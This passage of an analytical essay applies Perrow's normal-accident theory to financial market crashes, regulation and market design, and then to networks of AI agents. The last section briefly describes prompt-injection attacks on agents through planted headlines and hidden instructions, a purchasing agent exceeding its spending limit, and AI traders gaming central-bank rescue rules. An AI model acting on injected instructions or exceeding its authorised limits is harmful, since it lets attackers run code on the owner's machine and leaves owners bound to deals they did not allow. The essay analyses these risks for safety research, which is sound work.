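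Sammarco's own experiment tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system harder to understand. He asked 32 people to operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system. Half began with the complex version, so that practice would not favour either. They rated the complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Sammarco had also calculated 15 measures of complexity from a diagram of how the system's variables depended on one another, and five of them correlated with the ratings. The experiment provides no evidence about accidents, because it recorded only opinions about a system that could not hurt anyone. It does show that researchers can measure complexity from a design before anything has gone wrong, which avoids the circularity in Perrow's chart.

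Researchers could run a similar test in markets by scoring trading firms or exchanges on complexity and slack, then counting their accidents over the next several years. They would need system designs and failure records, most of which are secret.

### The dispute over 2008

Without a measurement, people have to argue about individual cases, and they have disagreed most about the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Guillén and Suárez argue that American finance had become more complex and more tightly coupled since the late 1990s. Large banks and the insurer AIG had set up units in London, far from head office, to create new products. Mathematicians designed the products and managers decided how much to invest in them, so nobody had a coherent view of the whole. By the end of 2007, financial institutions had three times as much leverage as in the late 1990s.

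Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, apply Perrow's terms step by step. They treat home loans as the components that failed, as defaults became unusually common. These failures then interacted in ways that bankers and officials were poorly equipped to control. Palmer and Maher also say that wrongdoing contributed to the meltdown.

Perrow did not accept that the theory fitted the financial meltdown. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, he argued that executives and officials knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and the public to great risks. He thought complexity and coupling had only made deception easier and spread the damage further. He blamed the power of financial elites, who had changed the rules to suit themselves. Power was an older interest of his. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*,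 he recalls deciding in 1979 that "something other than power" was at work at Three Mile Island. Hopkins had already warned that adding interest groups and power to the theory replaces it instead of extending it, and in 2010 Perrow kept the two explanations separate.

There is evidence that some important people did not understand what they were dealing with. Suppose a security pays out unless five mortgages all default, and each has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 3.2 million. If all five borrowers default together or not at all, the chance is one in 20. Harford (2011) explains in *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor* that few people realised how badly a small mistake in such assumptions could hurt them.

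Harford's account of AIG is closer still to Perrow's idea of a hidden interaction. AIG had insured bonds against default, and an insured bond took on its insurer's credit rating. When the rating agencies downgraded AIG, the bonds' ratings fell too, and rules meant to keep banks safe forced some banks to sell them. Even a bank with no subprime loans could be forced to sell. Days before AIG's rescue, its chief executive gave Timothy Geithner, who supervised Wall Street's banks, a note on how exposed those banks were to AIG. Geithner was busy with the collapse of Lehman Brothers and barely looked at it.

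People can know that a business is reckless without knowing where its losses will end up. A chapter on Lehman in *Markets on Trial*, the 2010 volume that also contains the papers by Perrow, Guillén and Suárez, and Palmer and Maher, argues that financial panics are typically triggered by hidden losses. Perrow better explains why there were so many bad loans, but his critics better explain how losses on American mortgages became a worldwide crisis. He partly concedes this when he says that complexity and coupling made the consequences more extensive.

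### What Perrow's refusal means for markets

Perrow thought the theory covered finance. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* includes banking and financial systems, and he later told Harford that the complexity of finance "exceeds the complexity of any nuclear plant I ever studied". He objected to calling the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because of how people had behaved.

That condition is hard to meet in a market. Perrow writes that in the purest kind of system accident there is no pressure to produce and "no one did anything seriously wrong". Trading firms are always under pressure to make money, and someone has usually cut corners. The Flash Crash, Knight's loss and Citigroup's mistaken order all fail the condition. The losses of August 2007 might meet it, since the funds involved had hedged carefully, though they had probably borrowed too much. If the condition were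 applied strictly, the theory would cover almost no market accidents, and nobody could test it on markets.

Silvast and Kelman's point about boundaries also applies to greedy executives. They are an outside cause if the system is only a network of contracts, but their behaviour is part of how the system works if it includes the bonuses and competition that rewarded them. Müssig (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, leans towards the wider boundary and recommends reducing the pressure to make profits. But if the system includes everyone's motives, every fraud counts as a system accident and the term no longer explains anything.

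A more useful question is whether the accident would still have happened if everyone had been careful. In 2008 careful lenders would have made far fewer bad loans, so Perrow's refusal to call the crisis a normal accident makes sense. In 1987 the pension funds that bought portfolio insurance were being careful, and their precautions drove prices down. The theory adds most in cases like 1987, and these are the ones to look for when asking whether automation has made normal accidents more common.

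### What to count

Calculating an accident rate requires a definition of an accident and a denominator. The official record is a poor basis for counting mistaken trades, because it consists largely of trades that exchanges agreed to cancel and it changes when the rules do. For example, a count of cancelled trades would miss some of the most extreme Berkshire Hathaway trades of June 2024, because the exchanges let them stand.

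Outages are easier to define. American exchanges have had to report serious system failures to the SEC since 2015, but the reports are confidential. A simple count would also give a ten-minute fault on one of seventeen share exchanges the same weight as CME's ten-hour halt, which closed markets with few substitutes.

Large reversals, in which a price plunges and recovers within minutes, come closest to what people mean by a flash crash. Researchers can find them in price data without relying on anyone to report them. Comparing them with the past is difficult because, before trading was computerized, the printed record of prices often ran late on busy days, so a brief plunge in one share could leave little trace.

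Whether accidents have become more common can depend on whether they are measured per trade or per year. Suppose a market has ten accidents every year while annual trades grow from one billion to ten billion. The rate per trade falls by 90 per cent, but the rate per year stays the same. An engineer who wants to know whether the machinery is improving should use the rate per trade. A saver or a regulator cares more about the number of accidents each year and their cost.

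Small errors are plentiful enough to count, but large accidents may not follow the same trend. *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data* (2007) compares everyday injuries and illnesses at American chemical plants with their major accidents between 1996 and 2000. It finds only weak evidence that good everyday safety prevents major accidents.

### Has the risk "never been lower"?

The most confident claim about accident rates in markets comes from Kumiega and colleagues, who wrote in January 2016 that the risk from market machinery had never been lower. Their main calculation starts with the 300 million messages that CME's trading system received each day. They assumed that the world had five exchanges of this size, which gives about 380 billion messages a year. (The paper gives 3.8 trillion, but its error rate matches the smaller figure.) In a quick news search, they found 31 possible mishaps between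 1 August 2011 and 31 July 2012. They assumed that each involved 10,000 bad messages, for a total of 310,000, or about 0.8 per million. Manufacturers who follow the Six Sigma quality standard aim for no more than 3.4 defects per million.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 10,000 messages and on the dates. Knight Capital's accident happened on 1 August 2012, the day after the count ended, and produced more than 4 million mistaken trades. If the year had run one day later, the same method would have given at least 11 errors per million, over three times the Six Sigma limit. One accident can change this measure so much that it is not a good guide to rare, large accidents.

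Kumiega and colleagues' other evidence is better because it counts real events. When an American exchange is slow or stops responding, other market participants can declare "self-help", which lets them ignore its quotes and send orders elsewhere. Nasdaq's figures show far fewer of these declarations each year from 2010 to 2014, and some months had none, although the number of trades did not fall. Kumiega and colleagues say the data are limited but were all that was public.

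They also compare electronic trading with the old trading pits. In their example, a pit trader makes 1,000 trades a year, and the buyer and seller later disagree about the terms of ten of them. That is an error rate of 1 per cent, compared with roughly one in 100 million for electronic markets. The pit figures are only an illustration, but such disputes were common enough that futures exchanges held special sessions to settle them. Automation has almost certainly made this kind of error much rarer. But a disputed pit trade concerned two people, who could settle it after the close, while a faulty program can repeat its mistake thousands of times a second in markets that other people use.

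Leveson and colleagues' distinction between reliability and safety explains why both sides can be right. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Kumiega and colleagues measured reliability, but in the Flash Crash share prices collapsed even though most parts were reliable. Perrow could accept nearly everything in their paper, in which they also warn that mishaps can come from unexpected interactions between otherwise safe components, and that nobody can remove them all.

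Events since then make the claim harder to make about today's exchanges. CME had three major outages in the three months to late February 2026, and a network fault at Nasdaq's data centre cut off price feeds that October. But a cluster like CME's may be due to chance. If an exchange averages one major outage a year, there is roughly a one in four chance that three will fall within a three-month period at some point in a decade.

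Official counts of trading pauses are not a useful measure of the long-term trend in accidents. The American price bands did not exist before the Flash Crash, and many of the pauses they cause are a normal response to news. South Korea's sidecar tripped far more often in 2026 than in 2008, but computers already handled trading there in 2008, so the increase reflects turbulent prices more than automation.

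### More frequent, faster or larger?

The claim that automation has made market accidents worse can mean that they happen more often, unfold faster or do more damage, and the evidence differs for each.

Major crashes have been too rare for anyone to show that their frequency has changed. Suppose they used to happen once a decade and automation has doubled the rate. Over 15 years we would expect three instead of one and a half. But even at the old rate there is a 19 per cent chance of three or more, so three crashes would be weak evidence that the rate had changed. We would need about a century of data to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Small errors are more common than major crashes, and the limited evidence suggests that they have become rarer per trade. It is less clear whether they have become rarer per year, because there are so many more trades.

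Sudden crashes, interactive complexity and stale prices all existed before automation. On 28 May 1962 the Dow fell 5.7 per cent, when people on the exchange floor made every trade. The ticker tape, which printed prices for brokers around the country, ran far behind, so investors were selling without knowing the current price. By the close on 31 May, two trading days later, the Dow was above its level before the fall. The SEC later blamed a complex interaction of causes.

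| Crash | Fall in the Dow | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 1962 | 5.7% | One day | Two trading days |
| 19 October 1987 | 22.6% | One day | More than a year |
| 6 May 2010 | About 9% at the low, 3.2% at the close | Much of it in five minutes | Mostly within 15 minutes |

The evidence that automation has made accidents faster is much stronger. In 1962 a broker had time to telephone a client during the fall, even if the price was out of date. In 2010 the steepest part of the fall in the E-mini lasted about 15 seconds. Knight built up billions of dollars of unwanted shares in 45 minutes, which no group of human traders could have done by accident. Prices also recover faster, because the programs that withdraw can return within seconds. But an investor whose stop-loss order sold at the bottom still takes the loss unless the exchange cancels the trade.

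There is no sign so far that automation has made accidents larger. The Dow's largest one-day percentage fall is still that of 19 October 1987, when computers already carried many orders but people did most of the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million, but Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost over £800 million at Barings Bank by 1995 without any malfunctioning software. Markets could also break down for longer before trading was electronic. In 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed every Wednesday for about half the year because brokers could not keep up with the paperwork, whereas CME's halt in November 2025 lasted about ten hours.

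The costliest recent crisis, in 2007–2009, came from bad loans and leverage and took many months to develop. Guillén and Suárez estimate that AIG's collapse alone cost taxpayers $180 billion, almost 400 times Knight's loss. Fast trading accidents have stayed small by comparison partly because they ended before lenders started making margin calls. If a flash crash happened late in the day and prices stayed down overnight, leveraged investors would have to find cash by morning, and the slower cycle of forced selling could begin.

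## Can well-run firms prevent these accidents, or must markets be redesigned?

Perrow could not see how an organisation could have both strict central command and the freedom to improvise, and he expected accidents wherever a technology needed both. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that seemed to manage both. They looked at American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts classed an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not.

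### The five habits

On a carrier, orders come down the Navy's chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Karl Weick and others later summed up such practices as five habits. High-reliability organisations search for small failures, which may be signs of larger ones. They distrust simple explanations of what went wrong, keep track of what is actually happening in daily operations, and prepare to contain and recover from errors they cannot prevent. In an emergency, they let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever that person's rank. The last habit is their answer to Perrow's dilemma, since it keeps command centralised for routine work but moves authority when something goes wrong.

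Both sides agree that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous. They disagree about whether good organisation can prevent serious accidents indefinitely or only make them rarer. As Leveson and colleagues point out, the evidence can support either view. The close calls with nuclear weapons that Sagan documented could mean that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that the organisations in these studies had an easier task than it seemed. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a controller's mistake. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews can delay landings or cancel flying in bad weather. If these systems are loosely coupled, their safety records are not evidence that good habits make up for tight coupling.

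The organisations studied had other advantages too. Their technology changed slowly, their staff understood it almost completely, and safety was either the organisation's main purpose or easy to put first. A trading firm exists to make money, changes its software often and faces rivals who are trying to outwit it. Because the researchers chose organisations for their good records, they would have left out any that had the same five habits and a bad record. The studies therefore cannot show how much the habits contributed.

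### Two cables and one anchor

Min and Borch looked for the same habits in automated trading. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and they closely studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff. Tyler trades futures at high speed, mainly on the CME, and uses a machine-learning system to derive its trading strategies from data. The firm gave the researchers access cards, 324 pages of internal documents and permission to name it.

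In February 2017 Tyler was monitoring its trading system near Chicago through a network provider with two transatlantic cables. The provider kept the cables far apart so that a single accident would not cut both, but a ship dragging its anchor did.

The trading system was in the CME's data centre and kept working, but staff in London learned through an automatic alert that they could no longer follow its orders closely. The head of trading took charge, as the firm's procedure required, and switched to a manual monitoring tool that the CME provided. He also worked with the firm's engineers, the network provider and the CME to find the cause. The manual tool was slightly slower than the lost connection, so he decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch, which cancelled the firm's orders and stopped its trading.

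The network came back about 12 hours later. Staff checked the whole system and all the orders, kept a backup network running for another 12 hours, and then reviewed their response.

Trading firms routinely use a kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler used its kill switch when its trading was working and only the monitoring had suffered. Knight's staff, by contrast, left their router running while they looked for the fault. Min and Borch find all five habits in Tyler's response. For example, the head of trading led the response, although others at the firm knew more about machine learning.

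Even so, it took almost 30 minutes to stop trading. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and at its average rate a runaway program would build up about $4.4 billion of unwanted positions in half an hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tyler's program was behaving normally, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure. But a well-prepared staff still needed time to work out what had happened and agree on a response. Min and Borch conclude that good habits need to be backed by automatic controls. A firm limit on a program's positions would take effect without waiting for staff to agree.

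In 2018 Tyler also hired an American law firm to simulate a market panic, followed by a mock lawsuit in which Tyler had to account for its actions. In the scenario, several of Tyler's strategies interacted badly and built up huge positions while the monitoring was faulty. Staff had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged the existing protections "extremely strong", but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

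A rehearsal like this can prepare people for surprises, but it cannot include interactions its designers have not thought of, which are the ones that worried Perrow.

The study's larger limitation is that Tyler is unusual. Min and Borch think it has probably gone further than most trading firms in adopting these habits, and they do not compare its accident record with that of less careful firms. They also began their fieldwork months after the cable incident, so they had to reconstruct it from interviews and documents. Tyler hoped to set a standard for the industry and had an interest in looking reliable. Min and Borch checked accounts from different staff against one another and against internal records, and became convinced that the firm's commitment to reliability was real. Their study therefore shows that a trading firm can work this way, but not how many accidents the habits prevent.

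### When prudence drains the market

Tyler's withdrawal was prudent, and one medium-sized firm's absence was unlikely to disturb the market. But many firms withdrawing together can destabilize it, as happened in the Flash Crash when firms' data checks and loss limits were triggered. Min and Borch call this a paradox, because practices that make each firm more reliable can make the market less stable.

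Suppose ten market makers share the buying equally, and a large sale lowers the price by 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the fall doubles when half of them leave. If one market maker withdraws, the same sale lowers the price by 0.56 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. If nine withdraw, it lowers the price by 5 per cent. Each firm that leaves avoids a loss, while others bear most of the cost of its absence. Each departure also gives the remaining firms a stronger reason to leave.

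Aviation has a similar problem. A sailor on a carrier can safely call off a landing because there is usually little other traffic nearby. Leveson and colleagues report that at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing and climbed away have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots were right to avoid the danger they could see, but they had no view of the whole airport. Leveson and colleagues would let pilots keep the right to break off a landing, and would change the runways or procedures to make doing so safe.

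Min and Borch want trading firms to pay attention to events outside the firm as well as inside it. That would help a firm notice a cut cable or a rival's runaway program. It would not solve the paradox, since Tyler withdrew because it took an outside event seriously. Many trading firms depend on outside network providers, so a single cable fault could lead several careful firms to withdraw at the same time.

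### Rules for trading firms

Regulators have made some of these precautions compulsory. The European Union's MiFID II, which took effect in 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls, to test and monitor their systems, and to plan for failures. Min and Borch object that the directive does not define terms such as "suitable" or "appropriate", so a firm could comply without making the market much more stable.

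That is true of the directive, but an EU regulation that accompanies it is more specific. Firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once. They must check the price and size of each order before sending it, and test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. Their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. Staff must then respond in good time, but the regulation sets no deadline.

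American rules set separate requirements for brokers and exchanges. Under the SEC's market access rule of 2010, brokers must automatically block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. A later rule, Regulation SCI, requires exchanges and other central systems to test their technology and report failures, but it does not cover ordinary trading firms. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

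In futures markets, the CFTC proposed detailed rules for trading firms' algorithms in 2015. It replaced the proposal in 2020 with three broad principles, which leave the exchanges to decide what controls their users need.

Testing also has a limit that stricter rules would not remove. Firms commonly test a strategy on past market data, but old prices do not respond to new orders, so the test cannot show how rival algorithms would react. The firms that Min and Borch interviewed therefore tend to start a new strategy small and expand it gradually. This limits the damage from a surprise, though a strategy that is harmless at a small size may behave differently at a large one.

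All these rules apply to individual firms or exchanges. They would have helped against Knight's accident, which began inside one firm. They do less against many firms withdrawing from the market at once, and requiring every firm to have a kill switch makes such a withdrawal easier.

### Simpler products and less borrowing

The alternative is to change the market so that it depends less on everyone's skill. *Regulating or redesigning finance* (Schneiberg and Bartley, 2010) compares the two approaches. Regulators can accept finance as it is and try to become good enough to oversee it, which means estimating complicated risks and learning to cope with those that nobody can estimate. Or they can use regulation to simplify financial products and reduce the links between them. Schneiberg and Bartley would also support separate parts of the financial system that run on different principles, such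 as credit unions, community banks and public banks.

Simpler products reduce complexity directly because they have fewer hidden links like those in the mortgage bundles of 2007, but they also protect buyers less precisely. For example, an airline that could buy only standard contracts on crude oil would still lose money if the price of jet fuel rose faster than the price of oil.

Separate subsectors loosen coupling because trouble in one need not spread to the others. But a subsector can still get into trouble itself, as the savings and loan associations did in the 1980s after they had all made the same kind of long-term loan.

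Limits on leverage reduce both coupling and hidden links, but they also leave investors with less money to buy when others are selling.

The factor k(L − 1)A in the leverage formula determines whether forced selling grows or fades, where k is the price's sensitivity to sales, L is the fund's leverage and A is its assets. Assets equal leverage times the fund's own capital, so for a given capital the factor is proportional to k(L − 1)L. Cutting leverage from 10 to 5 reduces (L − 1)L from 90 to 20. A limit that makes this cut therefore weakens the cycle of forced selling unless the loss of buyers makes prices more than 4.5 times as sensitive to each sale.

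Leverage limits do little to prevent accidents caused by faulty software. Min and Borch note that recent rules on excessive borrowing have not prevented disruptions that begin with technical problems.

### Auctions instead of races

Most exchanges process orders one by one, in the order they arrive. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions instead, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, for example a tenth of a second, and then finds a single price for all the trades.

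Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at $10.00 when news raises its value to $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast firms try to buy. An exchange that processes messages one at a time will process the cancellation first only one time in ten. Market makers pass on the expected loss to investors by charging a wider spread. In a batch auction, all ten messages usually arrive before the trade, so the market maker can cancel. If the cancellation arrives too late, the nine buyers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up towards $10.05.

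Budish and colleagues found that arbitrage opportunities between the E-mini and SPY typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit per unit traded stayed about the same. Firms had spent heavily on speed, but this had only raised the speed they needed to win the race.

Batch auctions loosen the coupling between machines. Every program gets the same time to read the latest prices, and firms have less reason to leave out checks that slow their code. But a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for a person to step in. The steepest part of the E-mini's fall in 2010 lasted about 15 seconds, long enough for 150 such auctions, and an algorithm that sold regardless of price could have kept selling in all of them.

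The effect of batch auctions on complexity depends on how many exchanges trade the same share. A single exchange is simpler with batch auctions than with continuous trading. But if 17 exchanges held auctions at different moments, traders would race from one auction to the next, so the exchanges would have to coordinate their timing.

Taiwan's stock exchange made the reverse change on 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with Korean shares before and after the switch. Market makers lost more to traders who traded against their outdated prices, and trading became more expensive overall. Both effects were strongest in the busiest shares. In the less active ones, a fall in other trading costs cancelled out the increase. Trading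 volume rose, while prices became more accurate by some measures and less accurate by others.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports narrower spreads and more stable prices after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading, but the disagreement may also come from the choice of comparison. The switch came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when all three markets were in turmoil. Indriawan and colleagues also had to estimate spreads from unfilled orders during the auction period, because auctions do not have ordinary quotes. Neither study tests whether auctions prevent flash crashes.

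The rise in volume helps explain why few exchanges want batch auctions. Exchanges earn money from trading, so a design that ends wasteful races reduces their revenue. In 2021 the American exchange operator Cboe won approval for periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to run them alongside continuous trading.

A speed bump is a smaller change. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to adjust some of the orders in its book when prices change elsewhere, before faster traders can trade against them at stale prices. This protects investors, but it hardly loosens coupling in Perrow's sense, because a person needs about 700 times as long to react. The speed bump also adds another special case to a market that already has many.

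### Making market makers stay

Min and Borch want market rules to address mass withdrawal above all. They suggest that exchanges could oblige market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods. The New York Stock Exchange similarly used to require its specialists, the floor traders responsible for particular shares, to buy in a falling market. The few specialists still working in May 2010 reportedly reduced some of the turmoil. Specialists had also faced complaints that they used their position to benefit themselves.

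The duty would have to specify a price, to rule out stub quotes like those in the Flash Crash. Suppose that a market maker must buy $1 million of a share at each of $98, $96, $94, $92 and $90 as the price falls from $100. After the last purchase, it holds shares that cost $5 million and has lost about $208,000. If the price returns to $100, it makes about $324,000. If the price keeps falling, its losses grow, and the duty may force it to buy still more.

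Market makers who stayed in the market during a flash crash would profit if the price recovered, but they cannot know at the time whether it will. A duty to stay would loosen coupling by guaranteeing some buyers, but it could bankrupt them. They would need more capital and would probably charge wider spreads on ordinary days. The duty would need an exception for a firm like Tyler that cannot monitor its own system, but an exception for any period of extreme volatility would defeat its purpose.

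### A separate market for people

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier proposed a larger change at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole conference in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026) starts from what he calls asymmetric understanding. AI traders learn how people think from the vast amount people have written, but people may be unable to work out why an AI trader acts as it does. He presents this as a scenario to prepare for and calls his policy ideas speculative. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

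If people cannot understand why a price is falling, they will hesitate to buy, and the market loses a source of stability. Brunnermeier would therefore divide trading between one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast AI trading. If the fast venue broke down, people could still trade on the slow one. The slow venue would also preserve human trading skills.

He argues that without such a fallback, a kill switch for AI trading is partly an illusion. Algorithms supply most of the standing offers in the market, so switching them off would remove buyers, interrupt trades that protect investors from risk, and set off margin calls. With two venues, regulators could shut the fast one and let essential trading move to the other.

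Separate venues reduce coupling only if the same share is allowed to trade at different prices on each. Otherwise, arbitrage will soon carry a crash from the fast venue to the slow one. The slow venue would also have to cope with a sudden flood of orders. If it normally handled 5 per cent of trading and the fast venue 95 per cent, a tenth of the fast venue's orders moving over in a crisis would nearly triple the slow venue's volume. Brunnermeier accepts that separation would make markets less efficient in normal times, just as watertight compartments make a ship less efficient.

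He also considers requiring a person to approve large trades by AI. If the threshold is too high, the AI acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve everything without looking. Approval also achieves little when the person cannot understand the trade, because someone would then be legally responsible without being in control.

Brunnermeier wants central banks to have simpler rules too. In a crisis, a central bank lends to firms that are short of cash but tries not to rescue firms that are bankrupt. AI traders could learn where it draws the line and arrange their positions so that a rescue looks necessary. A finely tuned rule gives them more details to exploit, so he prefers strict, blunt rules, even though these treat safe and risky behaviour alike, as does the leverage ratio that Bookstaber praised. He argues that a central bank could stay unpredictable only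 by making truly random choices within limits announced in advance. If it relied on vague statements, AI would find the pattern in its actions.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan doubts that the problem is so new. He asks whether the contest will be between people and AI, or between people who all use AI. He suggests that the greatest danger may be that AI systems all act alike, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. To see how similar they are, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and he got three different versions. This is a weak test for markets, because systems that write different verses can still sell at the same moment if they face the same margin call.

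Rajan thinks policy changes need more experience and debate. He points out that finance already has ways of dealing with traders whom nobody fully understands, including capital, collateral and limits on size and leverage. A lender can demand collateral without knowing how a borrower's algorithm works. But demanding more after prices have fallen forces borrowers to sell, so collateral works best when lenders ask for enough while markets are calm.

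## Are networks of AI agents complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense?

Most current AI agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as placing an order or messaging another agent, then feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Agents that trade shares and agents that book freight can run on the same model but leave people very different amounts of time to correct a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires an account of the interactions involved.

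### From single systems to populations

Maas's *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) argued that AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents and that many might be more prone to them than nuclear plants or aircraft. Nobody can fully understand how a neural network reaches its output, so operators may not recognise a near miss, whereas engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could at least tell afterwards that a valve had stuck. Maas also thought that AI systems in trading, cyberspace and war would act too fast for a person to stop them.

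Maas allowed for two kinds of exception. A court that uses an algorithm to help with sentencing still works slowly enough for people to spot errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons. Neither exception applies when AI systems compete, and he warned that rival military systems could set off a "flash war".

His argument shows that a single AI system can be hard to understand, but Perrow's complexity concerns how parts affect one another. The coffee maker on the airliner was easy to understand, and an opaque part can still behave predictably. The theory therefore applies better to many interacting AI systems than to one alone.

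The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that theories like Perrow's might one day become quantitative for settings with many AI systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applied Perrow's organisational dilemma to AI and argued that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex. Decentralisation does not loosen coupling in a market, because agents that take no orders from a centre are still coupled through the price.

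Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classified the failures of interacting agents by the agents' incentives. Agents may fail to cooperate although they share a goal, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude when they should compete. A normal accident can happen whatever the agents' incentives, so Perrow's theory applies across all three categories. It is closer to two of the paper's seven risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics. *New Report*, a post announcing the paper, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, though groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets.

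The most detailed treatment is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The report distinguishes systems by who governs the agents. One organisation may run them all, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Each step makes it harder for any one organisation to see the whole system or stop it.

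### The tests for complexity

Perrow's first test is whether unrelated parts sit close together. In an agent they often do, because the owner's instructions and a stranger's web page reach the model in a single stream of text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the published code of seven designs for trading agents. In one of them, ContestTrade, the model reads news and social media and also writes code that the owner's computer runs without further checks. Someone who planted a headline could therefore get a program to run on that computer.

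Many agents also share the same underlying model. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters was equally correlated, that implies a correlation of about 0.7. They also cite work by Ross and colleagues, in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. These studies are better evidence than Rajan's three versions of a nursery rhyme because they concern forecasts and trades. A company can choose different models for its own agents, but it usually cannot find out which models other companies' agents use.

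Language adds a hidden link that trading algorithms mostly lack. Two agents can exchange a message in a fixed format and still attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised". Reid and colleagues give an invented example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During the negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent did nothing wrong, and the buyer cannot undo the purchase alone.

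Unlike the pipes in a nuclear plant, the links in a network of agents can change while the system is running. An agent may connect to a new service in the middle of a task. The security firm Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions could make an agent set up a new chat connection through which an attacker's program could send it messages. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of one common type of tool server in early 2025 and 62 per cent a year later.

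Testing agents one at a time does not reveal such links. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes experiments by Erisken and colleagues in which adding up the results for individual language models did not predict how they behaved as a group. It also cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguishes two ways safe components can make an unsafe system. The components may interact in a way nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly along a link everybody knew about. Only the first clearly meets Perrow's definition of complexity.

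In one respect, agents are easier to understand than trading algorithms, because they usually produce their reasoning in ordinary language and an investigator can read what an agent wrote before it acted. Reid and colleagues call this readability somewhat fortuitous and warn that further training may erode it. The written reasons may also differ from what produced the decision. When agents belong to several companies, each company keeps its own records, and nobody may be able to combine them.

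Networks of agents are also still sparse. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. A customer-service system might use one agent to sort queries and another to answer them, but often only one is active at a time, and the first passes the whole conversation to the second. By Perrow's tests this is a linear system. Coding assistants that divide a job among several agents are more connected, and office agents sometimes interact unintentionally through a shared document or calendar.

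### The tests for coupling

An AI agent can be slow. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a popular design in which several agents discuss each trade, took more than four minutes to decide. A person could step in between two decisions by such a system, which is impossible with a high-frequency trading program.

A population of agents can act quickly even when each agent is slow. If 400 agents each decide once every four minutes, and their decisions are evenly spread, one of them decides every 0.6 seconds, though each owner would see only one slow agent. If checking an order took a person ten seconds, it would take about 17 people to keep up.

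Automatic hand-offs remove slack in a similar way. When people pass work along a chain, someone may notice an odd figure and telephone the sender. An agent may do the same, but a common design sends one agent's output straight to the next. An early mistake may then lead to an order, an invoice and a delivery before anyone checks.

How much this matters depends on whether somebody can still undo the action:

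| Agents that… | Time to step in | Can people undo the action? | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| trade shares | Minutes per agent, less than a second for a large group | Rarely, once a trade has gone through | Tight |
| move cryptocurrency | Seconds | No | Tight |
| negotiate purchases | Often days | Before the deal, yes; afterwards only through the seller or a dispute process | Loose until the deal closes |
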